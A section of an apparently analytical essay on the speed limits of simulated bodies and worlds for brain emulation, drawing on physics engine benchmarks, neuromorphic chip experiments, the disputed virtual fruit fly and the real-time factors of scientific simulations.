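Vision is the easiest of these to speed up. Different processors can compute different parts of one picture, since the light reaching one point on the retina mostly doesn't depend on the light reaching another. They can also start the next picture before the last one is finished, as long as the emulation doesn't notice the lag. A good graphics card can run a video game at 240 frames a second, which is already enough for an emulation that needs 30 frames per subjective second at s = 8. Adding hardware can raise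 the speed much further, at least until passing data around takes up the 33 microseconds.

Physics simulation is harder to divide among computers. Suppose the emulated person is reaching for the cup again. In each step, the physics engine finds which surfaces are touching, solves for the forces between them and moves everything a little. If the finger meets the cup in step 100, the contact force changes how the finger moves in step 101. A second computer cannot start step 101 early, because the finger's position and the brain's next command are not yet known. Even within a step, the forces are usually calculated through a series of approximations, each starting from the one before.

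Processors can share the work within a step, but there is little to share. A body has dozens or hundreds of joints, while a graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units, so most of them would be idle. A lecture in a Stanford graphics course (2024) noted that the simple worlds used to train software agents make poor use of a modern parallel processor. The usual remedy is to run thousands of separate worlds on it at once. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which describes a system that simulates the bodies of rats and fruit flies, reports that total speed rose in proportion to the number of worlds until the graphics processor was fully busy. This suits researchers who want many practice runs, but an emulated person needs one world that runs quickly.

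### Measured speeds for one world

The best direct measurements come from robotics. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, timed a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090. They used MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, in its original version for ordinary processors and in two versions for graphics processors, MJX and MuJoCo Warp. Each of their steps covers 20 milliseconds of robot time, made up of four physics steps of 5 milliseconds, and includes reading the robot's sensors. Multiplying the total steps per second by 0.02 and dividing by the number of worlds gives the speed of each world. These are the results for a robot whose limbs can collide with each other:

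| Version | Worlds at once | Total steps per second | Speed of each world, times real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, ordinary processor | 1 | 1,126 | 22.5 |
| MuJoCo, ordinary processor | 8 | 8,296 | 20.7 |
| MJX, graphics processor | 1 | 148 | 3.0 |
| MuJoCo Warp, graphics processor | 1 | 402 | 8.0 |
| MuJoCo Warp, graphics processor | 1,024 | 185,070 | 3.6 |
| MuJoCo Warp, graphics processor | 4,096 | 338,543 | 1.7 |
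| MuJoCo Warp, graphics processor | 8,192 | 377,642 | 0.9 |

The graphics processor simulates 335 times as much total robot time as the ordinary processor does with one world, but each robot on it runs more slowly. At the highest load, every robot runs slightly slower than real time. The same desktop computer could therefore give 8 emulations a body at about s = 21, or 8,192 emulations a body at a little under s = 1. Hardware like this is better suited to many slow emulations than to a few fast ones.

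MuJoCo's developers expect this difference. Their documentation describes the Warp version as optimised for the total number of steps and the original as optimised for the time taken by one step. MuJoCo's guide to MJX says that a single scene can run ten times slower in MJX than on an ordinary processor. With one robot, Warp was faster than MJX but still 2.8 times slower than the original, contrary to the guide's claim that Warp entirely removes this weakness. Newton, another engine for graphics processors, incorporates MuJoCo Warp, according to Google DeepMind and NVIDIA's *MuJoCo Warp (MJWarp)*, so it probably has a similar speed with one world.

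The original MuJoCo runs at 22.5 times real time, so each 5-millisecond physics step takes about 222 microseconds to compute. If the engine used 1-millisecond steps instead, to provide 1,000 touch updates a second, and each took as long to compute, the robot would run at about s = 4.5, close to the ceiling of 5 that the informal estimate gives for a brain on present hardware. At s = 1000, each of these shorter steps would have to be computed in 1 microsecond, about 220 times faster.

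An engine can run somewhat faster when it computes only physics. MuJoCo's guide reports 1.8 million steps a second for a simple humanoid on a 64-core processor running 128 threads. That is about 14,000 steps a second for each thread, or 71 microseconds a step, which would allow about s = 14 with 1-millisecond steps. In the same comparison, a data-centre graphics processor reached 950,000 steps a second across 8,192 humanoids, so each humanoid took 8.6 milliseconds to advance one step.

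A human body would be slower to simulate than either of these machines, which are rigid and have motors instead of muscles. The body is also a single connected mechanism, and MuJoCo Warp's developers are still working on the simulator's speed for connected mechanisms with more than about 60 degrees of freedom. The 2004 ergonomics model had over 300 degrees of freedom.

Robotics companies and the press usually give the total speed of many copies of a simulation, which is much larger than the speed of one copy. Genesis, a free engine released in December 2024, became known for running at 43 million frames a second, or 430,000 times real time, which is a total over many copies of a robot arm. The Decoder put the figure in its headline, *Genesis speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430000x faster than reality*. A critic's blog post claimed that Genesis was 150 times slower than advertised.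 The developers replied with new benchmarks and explained that they had measured the headline figure with the arm in a static setting.

*GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has since tested Genesis and six other engines on a cheaper graphics card, an RTX 5070. Simulating arms that moved at random, Genesis reached 11.1 million steps a second. Each step covered 10 milliseconds, so the total was about 111,000 times real time. But those steps were spread over 131,072 worlds, so each arm ran at about 0.85 times real time. When each world instead contained a stack of 27 cubes falling onto the floor, the total dropped to about 22,000 steps a second over 2,048 worlds, and each stack fell at roughly a ninth of real speed. Contacts between objects take a lot of computing, and a person who is cooking or getting dressed makes many of them.

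The headline claim and the criticism were both about totals. A Genesis world would presumably run faster alone than as one of 131,072, but the total is not enough to calculate how much faster.

### Coarser physics

The simplest way to speed up one world is to take longer steps or accept a rougher solution at each step. Al-Hafez and colleagues also timed the G1 on a different task, with only five permitted pairs of colliding parts and fewer rounds of approximation. The ordinary processor ran one robot at 39 times real time, compared with 22.5 times on the first task. The tasks differ in other ways, so the gain is only a guide. Removing only the collisions between limbs from the first task sped up the ordinary processor by less than 5%, because MuJoCo already discards pairs of parts that are far apart.

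Doubling the speed is useful but far short of the factor of 220. According to MuJoCo's documentation, cutting the number of approximations too far can make a simulation inaccurate or unstable. Instability is the more serious fault for an emulated person, who might see a cup jitter on the table or shoot off it.

Small inaccuracies in the simulated physics may hardly matter to an emulated person. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide, recorded where the cubes lay at the five-second mark, and compared 16 real trials with 16 simulated ones. For six of the seven physics engines tested, the average gap between real and simulated positions was between 2.5 and 5.4 centimetres. That would worry a roboticist, but an emulated person who knocked over a stack of blocks could not tell that one of them should have stopped a few centimetres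 to the left. In the seventh engine, Madrona, the cubes met too little friction and ended up 2 metres off on average, which anybody would notice.

An engineer might also compute different parts of the world at different rates. A small model of the skin and the object it is touching could run 1,000 times a second while the rest of the body ran 200 times a second. The small model has fewer parts to simulate, so each step should take less time. When contact changed suddenly, for example when a glass slipped, the two models could give inconsistent results for a few subjective milliseconds, and the slip might feel slightly wrong.

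### Detail only where the eye looks

A person with normal sight can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across, but only in the middle of the visual field. A view 120 degrees wide and 90 degrees high, drawn that finely everywhere, has about 39 million points. If a renderer kept full detail for a 5-degree square at the centre of gaze and used a tenth of the detail in each direction elsewhere, it would need fewer than half a million points, about 80 times fewer. (The real retina loses detail gradually, so this is only a rough guide to the possible saving.)

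A virtual reality headset needs a camera to track the pupil, whereas the body simulator computes the eye's direction and can pass it to the renderer immediately. If the new detail still arrives late, the person briefly sees a blur after each eye movement.

This helps only with vision. If a glass falls behind someone's back, the simulation must still compute enough physics to make the right noise at the right time, and the person may turn around to look at the pieces.

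### Signals sent directly to the sensory nerves

A detailed simulation of touch works out how the skin deforms, then how the receptors in it respond, then what the nerves transmit. A formula or stored table can skip these steps by converting contact force directly into nerve signals. The same approach could replace the picture on the retina with a direct estimate of optic nerve activity.

The designers would need to know what signals each nerve fibre normally transmits during every kind of contact the emulation might meet. If they had no data on a kind of contact, such as touching wet wool or getting a splinter, the program would have to estimate the signals. Errors would also be harder to find than in images. An engineer can see that the shadows in a picture are wrong, but might not notice wrong activity in a million nerve fibres until the emulated person complained.

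A direct signal reduces the computing needed for rendering, but the physics engine still has to calculate when and how hard a finger touches a cup, which is the slowest part of the touch loop. Activating the visual cortex directly would save even more computing, but it would not reproduce ordinary vision.

### Simpler worlds

A designer can reduce the computing needed by giving the emulation fewer things to collide with. MuJoCo Warp puts objects to "sleep" when they and everything touching them have stopped moving, and leaves them out of much of the calculation. A room with a hundred ornaments therefore takes little more computing than a bare one until someone disturbs the ornaments. In the developers' example, two robot arms handling eight objects need a working set of only 64 degrees of freedom, however large the rest of the scene is.

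The simulator can never stop computing the body, because even a seated person shifts, breathes and presses against the chair. The body therefore needs a minimum amount of computing even in an empty room. In very bare worlds, rendering the images can also take up most of the computing. When *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) trained a program to balance a pole on a cart by sight, the speed-up seemed to come mainly from faster rendering, and faster physics helped mostly at low image resolutions.

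The emulated person gives up variety. An office with a desk, a chair and a screen may be enough for a working day, but Sandberg and Bostrom warn that people could find a merely adequate world confining. That concern is stronger at high speed, because at s = 1000 a person spends nearly three subjective years in the office for every day that passes outside. Several emulations at the same speed could share one richer world. Sharing would reduce the total computing, but each step would take longer to compute because more people would be touching more things.

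### Special chips

Graphics processors are already specialised, and their speed comes with restrictions. *MuJoCoUni* (2026) says that programs for these chips usually have to fit contacts and other data into a layout that suits the hardware, which can limit what they can simulate. MuJoCo Warp, for instance, reserves space in advance for a maximum number of contacts, and the result is unpredictable if a scene exceeds that limit. Tipping a box of pins onto the floor could exceed it. The *MuJoCoUni* system, which runs batches of worlds on ordinary processors, was built partly to avoid such restrictions.

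Simulations run in batches on graphics processors may also not be exactly repeatable. In the ball-and-cubes test, three of the engines ran identical worlds side by side, and the cubes' final positions differed between worlds by 4 to 5 centimetres on average, apparently because the processor added numbers in a slightly different order each time. MJX and Genesis gave exactly the same results each time. An emulated person wouldn't notice the differences, but they would matter to a researcher who wanted to rerun the same day with one change.

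A chip designed for one world could support much higher speeds, because the body's equations would be built into its circuits and all its data would be kept close by. Nobody seems to have built one for this purpose, so its speed is a guess. Suppose that each step of the body simulation needs at least 1,000 operations in sequence, and that the chip performs 3 billion sequential operations per second. A step would then take a third of a microsecond, and the chip could provide 1,000 touch updates per subjective second up to about s = 3000, near the top of the range that Hanson expects to be common. If each step needed ten times as many sequential operations, the limit would be about s = 300.

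The same chip would be far too slow at s = 1,000,000, where it could do only three operations in a row before the next touch update was due. To reach that speed, Hanson assumes much faster circuits, which would allow about 500 switching cycles per touch update. An addition or multiplication takes many cycles, so each step of the body simulation could contain perhaps ten or twenty operations in a row, too few for any physics engine like today's. On such hardware, the brain might run at a million times real time while its simulated hand ran much more slowly.

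### When the world cannot keep up

A simulated world that falls behind the brain emulator does less harm than a slow robot, because the operator can make the emulator wait at each step until the simulated body catches up. The whole system then runs at a lower speed-up s, so demanding physics makes the run take longer without degrading the experience.

The speed could also vary from moment to moment. When an emulation sat still and thought, the physics engine would have little to compute, so the emulation might run at several times its speed while playing the piano. Its operator would have to slow the brain down whenever it handled something complicated, and speed it up again afterwards.

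## Experiments with simulated brains in simulated bodies

A digital brain simulation can pause between any two steps while its simulated body catches up. Analogue chips, which imitate neurons with electrical circuits instead of calculating what neurons would do, cannot easily pause, slow down or speed up. A simulated body connected to such a chip therefore has to keep pace with it at every moment.

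Researchers at Heidelberg University have done this with a chip called BrainScaleS-2, whose neurons run 1000 times faster than living ones. Their experiments are probably the clearest demonstration so far of a brain model, a body and a world all running near s = 1000. The brain models are tiny, and none copies a particular animal's brain.

### How the chip gains its speed

Each neuron on the chip is a small circuit that obeys the same simplified equation as many software models of neurons:

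C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V₀) + I

V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ its resting value, I the incoming current, C the capacitance and g the rate at which charge leaks away. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V drops to a reset value. The voltage responds to input over a time of about C / g, which is typically tens of milliseconds in a living neuron. The chip's designers chose components that shorten this time to tens of microseconds.

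Every neuron has its own circuit, so all of them run at once, and adding more doesn't slow them down. The prototype in these experiments has 32 neurons with 32 synapses each, and the full-size chip has 512 neurons with 256 synapses each. An ordinary digital processor on the same chip mainly adjusts the strength of the synapses, but the Heidelberg group also uses it to simulate bodies and their surroundings.

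### A bee that finds its way home

A foraging bee can fly straight back to its nest after a winding trip because its brain keeps a running total of how far it has gone in each direction. In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) reproduced this ability with 18 neurons on the prototype chip. They simplified the circuit from an earlier model of a sweat bee's brain, for example by using four compass directions instead of the insect's eight or nine.

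The bee's body and world consist of four numbers: two for its position on a flat plane, one for the direction of its head and one for its speed. It has no wings or legs, and the plane has no wind or obstacles. Each flight takes 200 milliseconds on the chip and represents 200 seconds of biological time.

For the first 50 milliseconds, the processor moves the bee at random and sends sensory signals to the neurons. Four compass signals show which way the head is pointing, and two others show how fast the ground is passing each eye. Eight memory neurons each receive a steady stream of background spikes through an adjustable synapse. Movement past the eyes strengthens that synapse, while the matching compass signal weakens it, so the eight firing rates together represent the distance and direction home.

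Another eight neurons compare the direction home with the direction the bee is facing. They pass the result to two motor neurons, one for each side. After 50 milliseconds, the processor stops the random walk and lets the motor neurons steer. The bee turns when one fires faster than the other, but its speed stays constant. It typically reaches home about 50 milliseconds later and circles there until the flight ends.

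The processor generates the compass and eye signals and calculates each change in the memory synapses. It therefore computes the running total digitally, and the 18 analogue neurons read out the total and use it to steer.

The processor runs at 100 MHz and updates the bee every 100 microseconds, or ten times per second of biological time. That allows 10,000 processor cycles for each update, but the processor cannot spend them all in one go. The sensory signals can call for a spike every 10 microseconds, and a full update takes longer than that. Schreiber and colleagues therefore split the update routine into three parts and had the processor send spikes in between:

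1. Move the bee and refresh its sensory signals.
2. Read the strengths of the memory synapses and calculate their new values.
3. Write those values back, convert the motor neurons' firing into a new heading, and record the bee's position.

Ten updates per biological second is a hundredth of the rate that realistic touch may need. A honeybee flies at roughly 7 metres a second, so it would move 70 centimetres between updates, which is adequate over an empty plane but too far for landing on a flower. At 1,000 updates per biological second, the same processor would have only 100 cycles per update, hardly enough to calculate the forces on the bee's six feet.

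The simple body was enough for the task. Across 1,000 flights, the bee always set off home in the right direction. It then circled a point that was, on average, 4.9% of the median outward distance from the nest. Some of that error arose because manufacturing differences make each of the chip's analogue neurons respond slightly differently. The researchers reduced the error by evolving the strengths of 26 connections. In each generation they tested 15 bees with different connection strengths, scored how closely and tightly each one circled the nest, and drew the next 15 sets of strengths from around an average weighted towards the best bees. After 320 generations the error was 1.0%.

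### Why the experiments run slower than the chip

The evolution experiment took 32 minutes and included 4,800 flights, which would have taken more than 11 days in real time. The experiment as a whole therefore ran about 500 times faster than real time, although the chip ran 1,000 times faster during each flight.

At 200 milliseconds each, 4,800 flights take only 16 minutes. The experiment's other 16 minutes presumably went on work between flights. A host computer has to send the settings to the chip before each flight and read back the bee's path and the neurons' spikes afterwards. The evolutionary procedure also has to calculate each new generation. Faster neurons don't speed up any of this work. If the neurons ran ten times as fast, the flights would take 1.6 minutes, but the whole experiment would still take nearly 18.

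(The paper also mentions that each bee's score was an average over three flights. Three full flights for every bee would have taken 48 minutes on the chip, so the timing seems to assume one flight each.)

A laboratory could shorten the eleven days by flying all 15 bees of a generation at the same time on 15 real-time machines. But it could not start the next generation until it had the scores from the last one, so 320 generations of at least 200 seconds each would take at least 17.8 hours. Schreiber and colleagues point out that adding more real-time machines would not shorten that. The single fast chip was still 33 times quicker than the 15 real-time machines would have been. With 15 fast chips, the experiment would take about two minutes if the work between flights took no longer than before.

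An earlier experiment on the same kind of chip also ran about 500 times faster than real time, but for a different reason. In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2019), Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues taught 32 neurons to play a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to catch a bouncing ball. In each round, the processor sends the neurons a burst of spikes that indicates which of 32 columns the ball is in. The neuron that fires most determines which column the paddle will move towards. The processor then calculates a reward, which is higher the closer that column is to the ball, and uses it to adjust all 1,024 synapses. Finally, it moves the ball and paddle.

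One round represents 200 milliseconds of biological time and takes 0.4 milliseconds on the chip. The neurons account for 220 microseconds of this. Learning takes up nearly all of the remaining 180 microseconds, and simulating the game takes negligible time. An entire run of 50,000 rounds took 25 seconds, including about 5 seconds of preparation, so it ran 400 times faster than real time. By the end of training, the paddle was in position to catch the ball from 93% of the columns on average.

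The neurons keep running while the processor calculates, so in each round they wait about 180 biological milliseconds for their next input. This delay is acceptable in Pong because the game works in turns, but it would be too long for controlling an arm in mid-reach, since the brain would go without feedback for nearly half the time.

Wunderlich and colleagues also ran the game on one core of an ordinary desktop processor, using NEST, a standard program for simulating networks of neurons. Each round took about 50 milliseconds, so the desktop also ran faster than real time, but only by a factor of four. Simulating the neurons took at most 4.3 milliseconds of each round. Most of the remaining time went to a learning calculation that nobody had tried to make fast. Both versions therefore lost much of their potential speed to learning. A brain emulation could have the same problem, because it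 needs its synapses to change in order to form memories, and the hardware has to make those changes as fast as it runs the neurons.

The bee and Pong experiments don't show that a detailed body could run at this speed. Wunderlich and colleagues write that the power of the on-chip processor limits how complex the simulated world can be. They suggest simulating the world on a separate computer or on several on-chip processors, but today's physics engines are too slow to run even a simple humanoid at s = 1000.

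The group has also connected the chip to a physical body. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) describes the Pong player, an early version of the bee and a machine called PlayPen. In PlayPen, spikes from the chip drive two motors that move a jointed frame, which slides a light sensor over a screen. The sensor's readings return to the chip as spikes. The group had to make the moving parts as light and simple as they could because the chip needs exceptionally quick movement and feedback. They list possible tasks, such as following a moving dot or tracing a line, but report no results for them. A small sensor on a light frame with two motors, as in PlayPen, is the sort of physical body that might suit a brain at s = 1000.

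### A million neurons and one foreleg

Larger brain models run much more slowly. In *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks*, Feldotto, Eppler and colleagues (2022) connected 1,005,905 simulated neurons, linked by about 1.6 billion synapses, to the foreleg of a simulated mouse on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer. The neurons represent a square millimetre of cortex and matching portions of the cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia, deeper structures that help control movement. More than 80% of the neurons are in the cerebellum.

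The mouse's body is far more realistic than the bee's, but the researchers fixed it in place with its left forepaw attached to a joystick, so only the upper leg, lower leg and foot of that limb can move. Eight simulated muscles pull on the bones at realistic attachment points, and the brain model controls three of these muscles.

This control of the leg was mostly a demonstration. The researchers measured the activity of one type of cell in the motor cortex and applied it directly to the three muscles. Feldotto and colleagues call this connection naive. In a living mouse, these cells act locally and send no commands to the spinal cord. A script held the leg steady for the first tenth of a second, and after half a second it stimulated the cells strongly. Their activity rose, the muscles contracted and the leg pushed the joystick forward. The software can run a closed loop, but in this test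 the inputs to the brain model followed the script, so the leg's movements did not affect them. The paper presents the experiment as a test of computing performance.

With the brain model on half of one computing node, the simulation ran at 0.0069 times real time, so one second of mouse activity took nearly two and a half minutes. Spreading the brain model over 16 nodes raised the speed to 0.048 times real time, or about 21 seconds for each simulated second. Doubling the number of nodes to 32 made the simulation slightly slower.

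NEST can simulate some networks faster than real time when it runs alone, so the link to the body caused part of the slowdown. The brain and body programs both stopped every 20 simulated milliseconds to exchange data, and starting and stopping NEST that often is inefficient. They also exchanged the data as text over a web protocol, which is easy to build but slow, and the developers were already working on a replacement. An emulation with realistic touch might need these exchanges 20 times as often.

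The simulated leg would also have limited the simulation's speed, even with an infinitely fast brain. Each 20-millisecond step of the body took up to about 80 milliseconds to compute, and about 20 later in the run, when the computation was easiest, so the body alone ran at between a quarter of real time and real time. It had only eight muscles on three moving parts, while a human body has about 600 muscles. But far less work went into making this body program fast than has gone into MuJoCo, so a better program could do much more in the same time.

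Feldotto and colleagues mention a larger brain model with a body from 2016, which connected 2.6 million neurons and 5.3 billion synapses to the simulated muscles and skeleton of a human fetus at 32 weeks. Its makers used it to compare what the cortex learns from touch inside and outside the womb. The environment was limited, but the fetus's sensory input depended on its movements, which makes it a better example of a working loop than the mouse.

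### Virtual worms and flies

Researchers can also test a brain model in a body by choosing an animal small enough to map completely. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have known how they connect since the 1980s. The OpenWorm project aims to simulate all of them, along with the worm's whole body and the fluid it moves through. A fruit fly's brain has hundreds of times as many neurons, and researchers published a complete wiring diagram of one in 2024.

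In March 2026 a San Francisco startup announced that it had used this diagram to "upload" a fly. Its video, which spread widely on social media, shows a virtual fly next to a display of flickering neurons. The fly wanders around a sandpit looking for pieces of banana and sometimes stops to groom itself, according to the critical essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The body is an existing model, NeuroMechFly v2, which runs in MuJoCo.

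Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (10 March 2026) calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step towards showing how a brain would control a virtual body. It also credits the outside researchers who produced the wiring diagram and brain models the fly depends on. The announcement by the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, goes further and attributes several distinct behaviours to the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics. The 95% accuracy it mentions in predicting motor behaviour is for an earlier model of the brain without a body, so it doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

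Most of the dispute is about what moved the legs. In a living fly, the neurons that control the leg muscles are in a nerve cord in the body, roughly equivalent to a spinal cord, and the wiring diagram covers only the brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain model could have controlled the body without a modelled cord. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes a partial answer from the company's Andregg. He says his team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body, but that they do know what the brain does when the fly is about to move in certain ways, and they connected that activity to the body model.

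This suggests that the simulated brain chose roughly what to do, such as walk, turn or groom, and that ready-made control programs determined how each leg moved. The simulated fly cannot fly, and only flaps its wings on the ground. Eon plans to scan a brain and body together, which is the right remedy.

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, warns of "Science by Press Release" in its rebuttal, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, and asks for clear definitions and agreed measures of success. The need for such measures became obvious two weeks after Eon's announcement, when other researchers released a preprint about what they called a digital sphinx. They had built a neural network from the wiring diagram of a roundworm and got it to control the body of a virtual fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

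A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for walking on six legs. The researchers argue that deep learning, a method for training artificial neural networks, can make up for a brain that doesn't belong to the body. A virtual animal that walks convincingly is therefore weak evidence that its brain model is right. Eon may have linked its fly's brain to the body by other means, but the sphinx shows that Eon's video could look just as good if the brain model were wrong. A better test would be to change the brain model, for instance by silencing a group of neurons, and check whether the virtual fly's behaviour changes as a real fly's does.

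*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of how neuroscience might help make AI safe, discusses "embodied digital twins". To make one, researchers would train a model on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour, instead of building it from a wiring diagram, and then give it a virtual body. Such a twin might behave very much like the animal without reproducing the causes of its behaviour, in which case it would not be an emulation. The review also warns that a copied brain can behave in unintended ways if it gets physical details wrong or receives different inputs from the original. Using a body model and leg controllers built by other researchers carries both risks.

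The argument over the fly is about control. The fly's speed hardly matters to that argument, because its brain and body are both digital and either can be paused until the other catches up. The Heidelberg experiments are more informative for an emulation that has to run fast, even though their brains are thousands of times smaller.

The fastest systems so far have the smallest brains and the simplest bodies:

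| System | Size of brain model | Body and surroundings | Speed, times real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bee, 2024 | 18 neurons | Position, heading and speed on an empty plane | 1000 during a flight, about 500 for the whole experiment |
| Pong player, 2019 | 32 neurons | A paddle that slides along one edge of a square, and a ball | About 500 per round, 400 for a whole run |
| Mouse foreleg, 2022 | 1,005,905 neurons | Three moving parts and eight muscles, with a joystick | 0.007 to 0.048 |
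| Human fetus, 2016 | 2.6 million neurons | Muscles and skeleton, with limited surroundings | Unclear |
| OpenWorm | 302 neurons | A whole worm in fluid | Unclear |
| Virtual fly, 2026 | More than 125,000 neurons | A whole fly that walks and grooms but cannot fly | Unclear |

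## Simulating an experiment instead of running it

An emulation held up by slow physical experiments could try simulating them instead. A chemist running at s = 1000 might mix simulated reagents in a simulated laboratory and read the result from a simulated instrument, with everything in the room running as fast as the brain. Faster computers would then speed up the experiments as well as the thinking. Whether this works depends on how accurate the simulated chemistry is and how long it takes to compute.

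### Worlds that look right and worlds that are right

A simulated cup of coffee only has to behave as the person drinking it expects, so it does no harm if it cools 10% too quickly. A simulated experiment has to answer a question that nobody has answered yet, so a wrong answer may look as believable as the right one. An emulated chemist cannot catch the mistake by examining the simulated experiment more closely, because every observation comes from the same model.

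Motor racing has simulators of both sorts. Musiu, Iacovacci and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing*, mention software agents that trained in the video game Gran Turismo and achieved superhuman lap times. Similar agents did not consistently beat human drivers in Assetto Corsa, a more realistic and less forgiving simulator. A player could enjoy either game, but an engineer who used the more forgiving one to choose settings for a real car might get the wrong answer.

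A simulation can be right without matching reality in every detail. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, and Sandberg and Bostrom think brains probably contain such dynamics. They accept an emulation that stays within the range of what the original might have done. Climate scientists use a similar standard. Their models may be able to predict how often it will rain in Hamburg in the 2040s, but not whether it will rain there on a given afternoon in 2040.

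### How fast scientific simulations run

A scientific simulation, like a simulated body, has a real-time factor, r, which is the simulated time covered by one step divided by the clock time needed to compute that step.

A climate model takes long time steps. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the planet's air, oceans, ice, plants and carbon on a grid with points 1.25 km apart. Each step for the atmosphere covers 10 simulated seconds. On 20,480 chips of the German supercomputer JUPITER, the model ran at 145.7 times real time, so each step took about 69 milliseconds to compute.

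Molecular dynamics, which computes the motion of individual atoms, has to take far shorter steps. The fastest machine for it is probably Anton 3, a supercomputer with chips built only for this purpose. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that 512 of its nodes can simulate 100 microseconds of motion per day for a million atoms. It was still the newest generation shown in a September 2025 presentation, *Anton 3 Capabilities and Enhanced Sampling* (Mackenzie, Robinson-Mosher and de Waal, 2025). If each step covers a typical 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), Anton 3 finishes one every 1.7 microseconds. That is about 40,000 times quicker than a step of the climate model, but the simulated atoms still move at roughly a billionth of their real speed.

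Other kinds of simulation fall between these two. Musiu and colleagues run a detailed model of a racing car in real time on a portable computer. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports on a simulation of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that biologists have stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. Simulating its 105-minute life cycle took six days on two graphics processors.

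Chip designers simulate a processor's circuits one clock cycle at a time. In *GSIM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated XiangShan, an open-source processor, as a network of 6.2 million registers and logic units. The widely used program Verilator simulated about 900 cycles a second, and their program was 7.34 times faster when the simulated processor was starting up Linux. The table assumes that the finished chip would run at 2 billion cycles a second.

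| What is simulated | Size and hardware | Simulated time per day | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air flow over the whole Earth (the SCREAM model) | 3.25 km grid with 128 layers, 32,768 graphics processors | 458 days | 458 |
| Full climate system (Klocke and colleagues) | 790 billion unknowns, 20,480 chips | 145.7 days | 145.7 |
| Racing car (Musiu and colleagues) | One car, a portable computer | About 1 day | About 1 |
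| Bacterial cell JCVI-syn3A (Yates) | 493 genes, 2 graphics processors | 17.5 minutes | 1/82 |
| Processor circuits (Chen and colleagues) | 6.2 million circuit elements, one desktop processor | 0.29 seconds | 1/300,000 |
| Molecules (Shaw and Moraes) | 1 million atoms, 512 nodes of Anton 3 | 100 microseconds | 1/860 million |

The SCREAM figure comes from Klocke and colleagues' survey of earlier models. Weather is an unusually easy kind of fluid flow to simulate quickly, because its cells are kilometres wide. In most methods, air or sound must not cross more than about one cell per step, so smaller cells need shorter steps. Suppose JUPITER simulated a large hall instead, with the same 30 billion cells of air but each only 1 cm wide. If the step shrank in proportion, from 10 seconds to 80 microseconds, and still took 69 milliseconds to compute, the simulation would run at about 1/860 of real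 time. This estimate is crude, because engineers can take longer steps in slow-moving air, but it suggests that it will be hard to simulate airflow faster than a wind tunnel produces it.

### Waiting for a simulated result

Chemicals in a real flask, like any physical objects, have a real-time factor (r) of 1. Simulating the experiment therefore shortens the wait only if the simulation's r is above 1, however fast the emulation runs.

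An emulated climate scientist at s = 1000 might want to know what a new policy would do over ten years. Waiting for the real climate would take 10,000 subjective years. Klocke and colleagues' model would simulate the decade in 25 days of clock time, or about 69 subjective years. The scientist might do better with a coarser model. On a 10 km grid and with fewer processes included, the same software reached about 800 times real time on 160 chips, which would cut the wait to 12 or 13 subjective years.

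Simulation can also be slower than the real process. If an emulated biochemist wants to watch a protein fold over one millisecond, the real molecule would finish in one subjective second, but Anton 3 would need ten days, or about 27 subjective years. The cell simulation is slower than a real cell by a smaller factor. It takes six days, or 16 subjective years, while a real cell would divide after 73 subjective days.

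Anton is still useful to biochemists because it shows where every atom is at every moment, which no instrument can do, and because they can simulate a protein without first making it in a laboratory. But the simulation runs slower than the real molecules move, so using it lengthens the wait for a molecular process to finish.

### Why detail makes a simulation slow

The fastest motion in a system usually limits how long each simulation step can be. Musiu and colleagues use steps of 1 millisecond because the forces in a tyre change quickly. With steps of 1.2 milliseconds, their simulated car still ran well at high speed but oscillated at low speed. Atoms vibrate trillions of times a second, so molecular simulations need steps of femtoseconds, even if the researcher only cares about a change that takes a millisecond. Simulating that millisecond in steps of 2 femtoseconds takes 500 billion steps.

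Adding elements also slows things down, as Chen and colleagues' figures for Verilator show:

| Processor | Circuit elements | Simulated cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| stuCore, a student design | 9,933 | 900,000 |
| Rocket | 234,807 | 30,000 |
| BOOM | 571,038 | 9,000 |
| XiangShan | 6,218,427 | 900 |

XiangShan has about 630 times as many elements as the student design and runs 1,000 times slower in simulation. Some of the simulation work is unnecessary. In one test, only about 4.6% of XiangShan's elements were active in a given cycle, and Chen and colleagues got much of their speed by skipping the rest with little overhead.

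A finer grid requires more computation because it has more cells and needs shorter time steps. When Klocke and colleagues went from a 10 km grid to a 1.25 km grid, the number of horizontal cells rose 64-fold and the atmosphere's time step fell from 75 seconds to 10, so simulating a day took about 480 times as much computation. The usual rule for such models is that computation grows with the cube of the resolution, because doubling the resolution doubles the number of cells in each horizontal direction and the number of time steps.

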